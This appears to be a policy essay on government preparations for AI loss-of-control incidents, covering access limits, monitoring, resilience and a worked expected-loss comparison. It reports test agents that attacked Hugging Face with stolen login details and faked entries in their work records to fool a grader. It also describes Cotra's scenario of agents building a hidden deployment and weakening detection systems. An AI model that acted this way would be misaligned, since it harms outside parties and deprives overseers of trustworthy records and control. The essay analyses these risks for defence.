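The specialists interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mostly agree with Desai about what OpenAI could have done. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the company Abundant Security, said OpenAI should probably have found a way to isolate the test computers. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had only just added monitoring that judges an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step separately, which he thinks should be standard. OpenAI's later account strengthens their case, because its staff had traced an alert to the test two weeks before the attack and let the test continue.

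Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagree about whether the agent went rogue. Woodward said it had not, because it did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Hobbhahn accepts "rogue" as a description of behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He told Stokel-Walker that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

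The agents' written reasoning supports Hobbhahn on this point. Many of them noted that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway, so a missing instruction cannot be the whole explanation. Developers also cannot list every forbidden action. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes an agent that cancelled another person's reservation after a user asked it to move them up a gym's waiting list. A rule against cancelling other people's bookings would have helped, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it.

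Desai is therefore right about responsibility but less convincing about the remedy. A company can be careless and its agent can still do something nobody foresaw. Dropping the word "rogue" need not make anyone complacent either. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) dismisses the word as a misleading way of treating software like a person, but also reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down.

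### Limiting what an agent can reach

If agents sometimes understand a limit and ignore it, developers need barriers that work without the agent's cooperation. Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), offers a method for choosing them. It grades events as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control, based on their severity (how many people they harm and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to interrupt). A deviation falls below the US government's economic threshold for a national-level event, while a strict loss of control is permanent, as human extinction would be. Stix and colleagues warn that without such grades, officials may raise undue alarm over small incidents and miss early signs of large ones.

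Researchers do not yet understand well which abilities and tendencies in a model lead to a loss of control, so the playbook focuses on what people can decide from outside the model. Operators should first consider where they plan to use the AI and whether a failure there could spread to other systems. They should then consider what the AI could act on and what they authorise it to do.

A water company might want an agent to predict when its pumps will fail. The agent needs readings from the pumps' sensors but not a connection to the pump controls, so the safest choice is not to build that connection. If the engineers need it for another reason, they can let the agent read the settings but not change them, and have a person approve every adjustment. Limiting the agent to the access it needs follows what security specialists call the principle of least privilege.

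These limits help whether or not an AI has dangerous goals. Stix and colleagues point out that a system could share its developers' aims perfectly and still malfunction. A pump controller that misreads a decimal point can do as much damage as one whose goal is to cause a flood, and the same barrier stops both.

The method is weaker against an agent that takes access nobody gave it, as the July agents did with stolen login details. It is also harder to use inside an AI company, because agents need code, chips and considerable freedom to do the company's research. The playbook lists AI research among the settings that may call for special care. In *AI 2027*, this access is what makes Agent-4 dangerous.

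The playbook's longer-term argument is more speculative. Stix and colleagues expect businesses and governments to give AI systems more access under competitive pressure, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which one serious fault could cause a loss of control. People would then have to prevent or contain that fault indefinitely. The playbook gives no probabilities, and regulators could keep AI out of some systems. But if the pressure is as strong as Stix and colleagues expect, a government that relies on limits today will also need emergency plans later.

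### A warning that may not come twice

Limits on access also depend on somebody noticing when an agent breaks them. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, thinks it may have been the last warning this clear. Late in August 2026 she described how a similar group of agents might go further by setting up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, weakening the systems meant to detect it and recruiting each newer model. The company would keep giving them work until they effectively ran it, by which time governments and armed forces might depend on its products. Cotra expected models to be capable of the first step within about six months.

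Cotra expects less warning next time because agents could fool people with the techniques the July agents used to fool an automated grader. Those agents faked some entries in the records of their own work, and human investigators read the same records. She also fears that companies will hide the symptoms of such behaviour without removing the cause.

If an AI incident can go unnoticed by everyone at the company, the most valuable preparations are monitoring inside AI companies, records that agents cannot alter, and outsiders with enough access to check both. A law that makes companies report incidents would do little in that case. Verma (2026) argues similarly in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do, and that nobody can contain a loss of control without detecting it.

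The motive is the weakest part of Cotra's account. The July agents wanted to pass a test and rarely thought about hiding from people. Protecting a secret deployment for months, across several generations of models, would require a lasting shared goal, and no investigator has found one. Warnings have also continued. Mapping Ignorance mentions later cases involving Anthropic's and Google's models, and reports that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

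Those cases do not refute her, though, because clumsy agents are the easiest to catch. The public would see much the same list of incidents whether or not more careful agents existed. A government can act on part of her advice without settling that question, because tamper-proof records would also help a company catch ordinary cheating in tests, and would have made the July investigation easier.

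### Preparing to absorb the damage

Another approach is to assume that some attacks will get through. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend less on how fast AI progresses than on how fast people and organisations change. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics overlook this because both groups treat the models' abilities as deciding everything.

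In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to restrictions on models because keeping dangerous models out of circulation relies on a single chokepoint. Publicly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay access by only months, and one discovery that makes training much cheaper could end that delay. Resilience measures, such as better security at a hospital, work wherever the attack comes from.

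They also appeal to history. Computer worms once caused billions of dollars of damage, and the lasting response was to fix software faster and pay people who reported flaws, not to restrict access to computers. Programs that automatically find software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet defenders have gained a great deal from them.

That second precedent is weaker than it looks, because a program that lists flaws still leaves somebody to plan and carry out the break-in, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a whole simulated company network without help. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan are replying, objects more broadly that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary government action. It is hard to build resilience in advance against a danger nobody has identified.

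Speed is the other difficulty. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues in *AI Preparedness* that attackers have a built-in advantage because they can ignore the purchasing rules, data protection law and long installation schedules that slow defenders down. Defenders may also be creating new weaknesses. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

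Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the earlier transitions were painful and that the US government is bad at this kind of work. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict one company. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That would take years, which is reasonable if AI's effects arrive over decades, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts. The essay also warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If AI instead improves as fast as it does in *AI 2027*, most hospitals will still lack their new software when the crisis comes.

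### Matching measures to premises

Much of the disagreement over preparations is about what an emergency would look like.

| Measure | Helps most if | Helps little if |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown powers | The model runs on computers whose owner officials can find and give orders to | Copies run on unknown machines, anyone can download the model, or the AI controls the off switch |
| Incident reporting | Small failures come before large ones and companies notice them | Nobody notices the failure, or the first serious one is already a catastrophe |
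| Attribution | The right response depends on who is responsible, and there is time to use the answer | Most of the damage happens within hours |
| Hardened infrastructure | Attacks come from many places, including criminals with downloaded models | The AI already has trusted access, or finds flaws faster than people can fix them |
| Limits on permissions | The agent does harm through access its operator gave it | The agent steals access, or competition pushes operators to drop the limits |
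| A pause | The danger comes from the next models of a few companies, and outsiders can check compliance | Dangerous models are already public, or a rival carries on in secret |

Some of these measures are worth much less on their own. Attribution took nine days in July, and for most of that time a government with a shutdown power but no way to trace attacks could not have used that power.

A pause is the hardest measure to justify if its premise is wrong, because needlessly stopping AI development delays new medicines and other benefits. Even so, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

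The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed that threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff to safety research or to making existing AI more widely available. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could support this, because those who expect slow progress think the condition will never apply.

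The proposed conditional pause depends on somebody measuring the threshold in time. If the evidence arrived as late as METR's public report on Anthropic did, the pause could start after the period it was meant to cover. The Institute for Progress also recommends more openness about automated research, which would have to come before the pause.

### The search for no-regret measures

Two think tanks have tried to find measures that would be useful whichever assumption proves right. CFG started with more than forty policy options for Europe and had evaluators rate each one for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff. The evaluators also chose their ten favourites. This process narrowed the list to twenty options. One is AI-powered cyber defence for important infrastructure, which CFG rates "critical" in an arms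 race or a takeoff and "valuable" in a plateau.

Rating options across five scenarios is much better than deriving a list of measures from one. But the ratings are judgements, and they do not weigh a measure's benefits in each scenario against its cost. The scenarios also come from CFG's earlier work, which largely left out a moderately capable agent that disobeys its operators, so an option that does well in all five could still be useless against such an agent.

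CFG adds that governments should not pick favourites from the list, because missing parts would undermine the whole. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of robust options. If a measure helps only when the others are also in place, a government that can adopt just three of the twenty cannot assume that those three are safe choices.

The Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist and Khan, proposes measures for the US. One criterion is that a measure should have benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. "Low-regret" suits the list better than "no-regret" would, as the recommendation to tighten controls on chip exports shows. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* notes that others want to remove such controls to keep China dependent on American chips, and anyone who accepts that argument would regret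 tightening them.

The case for technical expertise inside government is stronger. CFG wants governments to hire AI specialists at close to industry pay. The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, so that it can advise senior officials directly. Players in several crisis exercises asked for similar help. This agreement is not entirely independent, since people who study AI policy for a living might be expected to think governments need more AI expertise. Even so, it is hard to think of a future in which a government would be better off without the ability to assess an AI model.

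### A worked example with invented losses

Suppose a government can afford only one of three programmes. The figures here are invented, and a higher number means more harm.

| Programme | Loss in a fast crisis | Loss in a slow crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 100 | 50 |
| Shutdown powers | 60 | 40 |
| Monitoring | 90 | 10 |
| Resilience | 70 | 25 |

Monitoring works very well in a slow crisis because officials have months to act on what they learn. In a fast crisis, they learn of the danger too late to act. Shutdown powers work best when the danger is sudden and obvious. In a slow crisis, they may go unused while the harm builds, because there is no clear moment to use them. Resilience doesn't prevent either kind of crisis, but it reduces the damage from both.

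Let *p* be the chance that the crisis is fast. The expected loss, meaning the average weighted by how likely each case is, comes to

shutdown powers: 60*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 20*p*

monitoring: 90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 80*p*

resilience: 70*p* + 25(1 − *p*) = 25 + 45*p*

Monitoring beats resilience when 10 + 80*p* is less than 25 + 45*p*, so when *p* is below 15/35, or about 43%. Shutdown powers beat resilience when *p* is above 15/25, or 60%. Resilience is the best choice when *p* is between about 43% and 60%.

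When *p* is 50%, resilience leaves an expected loss of 47.5, only slightly less than the 50 left by each of the other two preparations. If resilience worked slightly less well, with losses of 73 and 28, it would not have the lowest expected loss at any value of *p*.

A minister who does not trust any estimate of *p* can compare regrets instead. Regret is the extra loss from picking the wrong programme for the crisis that arrives. Shutdown powers have zero regret in the fast case, but in the slow case they leave a loss of 40, compared with 10 for monitoring, so their regret is 30. Monitoring has a regret of 30 in the fast case. Resilience is not the best choice in either case, but its regrets are 10 and 15, so its worst regret is half that of the other two programmes. Even the weaker version of resilience has a worst regret of 18.

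This rule ignores probability. If a fast crisis had only a 5% chance, a minister who chose resilience to avoid regret would face an expected loss of about 27, compared with 14 for monitoring.

A programme's cost also affects whether it is a no-regret measure, one that saves more than it costs in either a fast or a slow crisis. Compared with no preparation, shutdown powers save 40 in a fast crisis and 10 in a slow one. Monitoring saves 10 in a fast crisis and 40 in a slow one, and resilience saves 30 and 25 respectively. If each programme cost 5 on the same scale, all three would be no-regret measures. At a cost of 12, only resilience would qualify.

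Suppose the minister attends an exercise in which the crisis is fast. The players see only the first column of losses. They correctly rank shutdown powers first, resilience second and monitoring a distant third, and the exercise report recommends a shutdown law. The exercise has in effect set *p* at 100%, although nobody argued for that figure. If the real crisis is slow, the country loses 40 when it could have lost 10.

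A scenario designer can create the same problem by choosing when the story begins. The July attack looks like a fast crisis if the story begins when agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but starting at the first warning sign in late May makes it a slow one, with about six weeks in which monitoring could have helped.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. They range from slower progress than expected to a takeoff, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can add a policy to each and compare how it performs. An exercise organiser with time for only the fast case could borrow part of this approach by asking the players, before they leave, what they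 would have bought if the same crisis had taken a year.
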